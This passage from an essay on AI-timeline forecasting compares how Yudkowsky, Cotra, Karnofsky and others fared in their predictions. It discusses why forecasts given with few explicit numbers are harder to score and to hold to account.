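If he earns no return on the money, the break-even probability of doom, p, is 50%. At a 5% annual return, p is about 6%, and at 5.5% he profits even if doom is impossible. The bet therefore shows little about what he believed. It also can't help his reputation, because unless he loses in 2030, nobody will be alive to give him credit.

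His suspicion about GPT matters more, because he used it to reject Cotra's date as an upper limit. Before GPT-4 existed, he mostly expected that a GPT network as large as Cotra's estimate for a human-level model, trained with the methods of the day, would behave like GPT-4 "but not much better". Nobody has run that exact experiment. Developers changed the design, added reinforcement learning and let models reason at length, and the resulting systems are now far more capable than GPT-4. But they are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and most first learn to predict text. Karnofsky had expected something fairly close to GPT to be a strong contender, and later developments favour his view.

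Mixture of experts turned out better than Yudkowsky expected, and developers now use it in many large models. His more general point about methods that need less compute did not depend on his guess about this technique.

Longterm Wiki, a reference site, scores the Olympiad forecast as correct, which is generous because the probability he gave might have been as low as 16%. Still, he gave the outcome at least twice the probability that anyone forecasting 8% did.

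The people he criticised also have forecasts that are still unresolved. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a $5,000 bet that Karnofsky wins if AI has changed the world economy dramatically by the end of 2044, with Caplan as the judge. Barnett argues that nothing has yet falsified a median forecast of about 2050 for transformative AI under Cotra's demanding definition. His own median is around 2045.

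### Why few numbers are harder to score

Forecasters with medians of 2025 and 2040 could both say that AGI will arrive "well before 2050." If it arrives in 2039, the second forecaster's median was excellent and the first's was poor, but both will get the same credit for the statement. Cotra's model, by contrast, gives a probability for every year. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, her 10% will look five times worse than a rival's 50%. Yudkowsky could gain at most a two-to-one advantage over her model by predicting a date before 2052, because the model already put the chance at 50%.

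Readers were also able to find the error in Cotra's algorithmic input because she had written the number down. They can't check an intuition in the same way. Comparing the errors people have found in her report with those they have found in his judgement therefore favours him, because he published less.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for saying in 2021 that her date was too late, but no extra credit for saying afterwards that this was obvious. In the comments on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, one participant explained that people will call the answer obvious whether or not anyone could have worked it out beforehand. Another replied that looking back at failed arguments is still worthwhile for learning what kind of thinking produced them. That is reasonable, as long as the person looking back remembers what seemed uncertain at the time.

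Critics also face social pressure. The post argues that campaigners spend much of their time trying to hold the attention of people who know too little to correct them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 post thought that rationalists defer to him much as others deferred to Open Philanthropy, and that both groups underestimate how much they defer.

Yudkowsky defends giving few numbers on the grounds that a bad number can be worse than none. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he says he avoids turning his intuitions about dates into probabilities because the probabilities might be "stupider" than the intuitions, and he might then rely on them. He also thinks alternative calculations and lists of caveats make readers trust a report more, even though so much uncertainty should have led its author to discard the model.

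A commenter in the 2026 LessWrong discussion had faced the same choice over a much smaller question. In 2015 the commenter's employer wanted an estimate of the size of the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than a factor of a thousand. The commenter explained this at the start of the report and, instead of a figure, gave a flowchart of how the market might develop and how to respond to each possibility.

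This works when a client can wait to see which branch comes true. A funder deciding whether to train researchers who will be useful in eight years has to act before it knows, and its choice implies some view of the date even if nobody writes one down. Yudkowsky accepts that his own behaviour also implies a probability distribution, but he denies that writing it down would make it any better.
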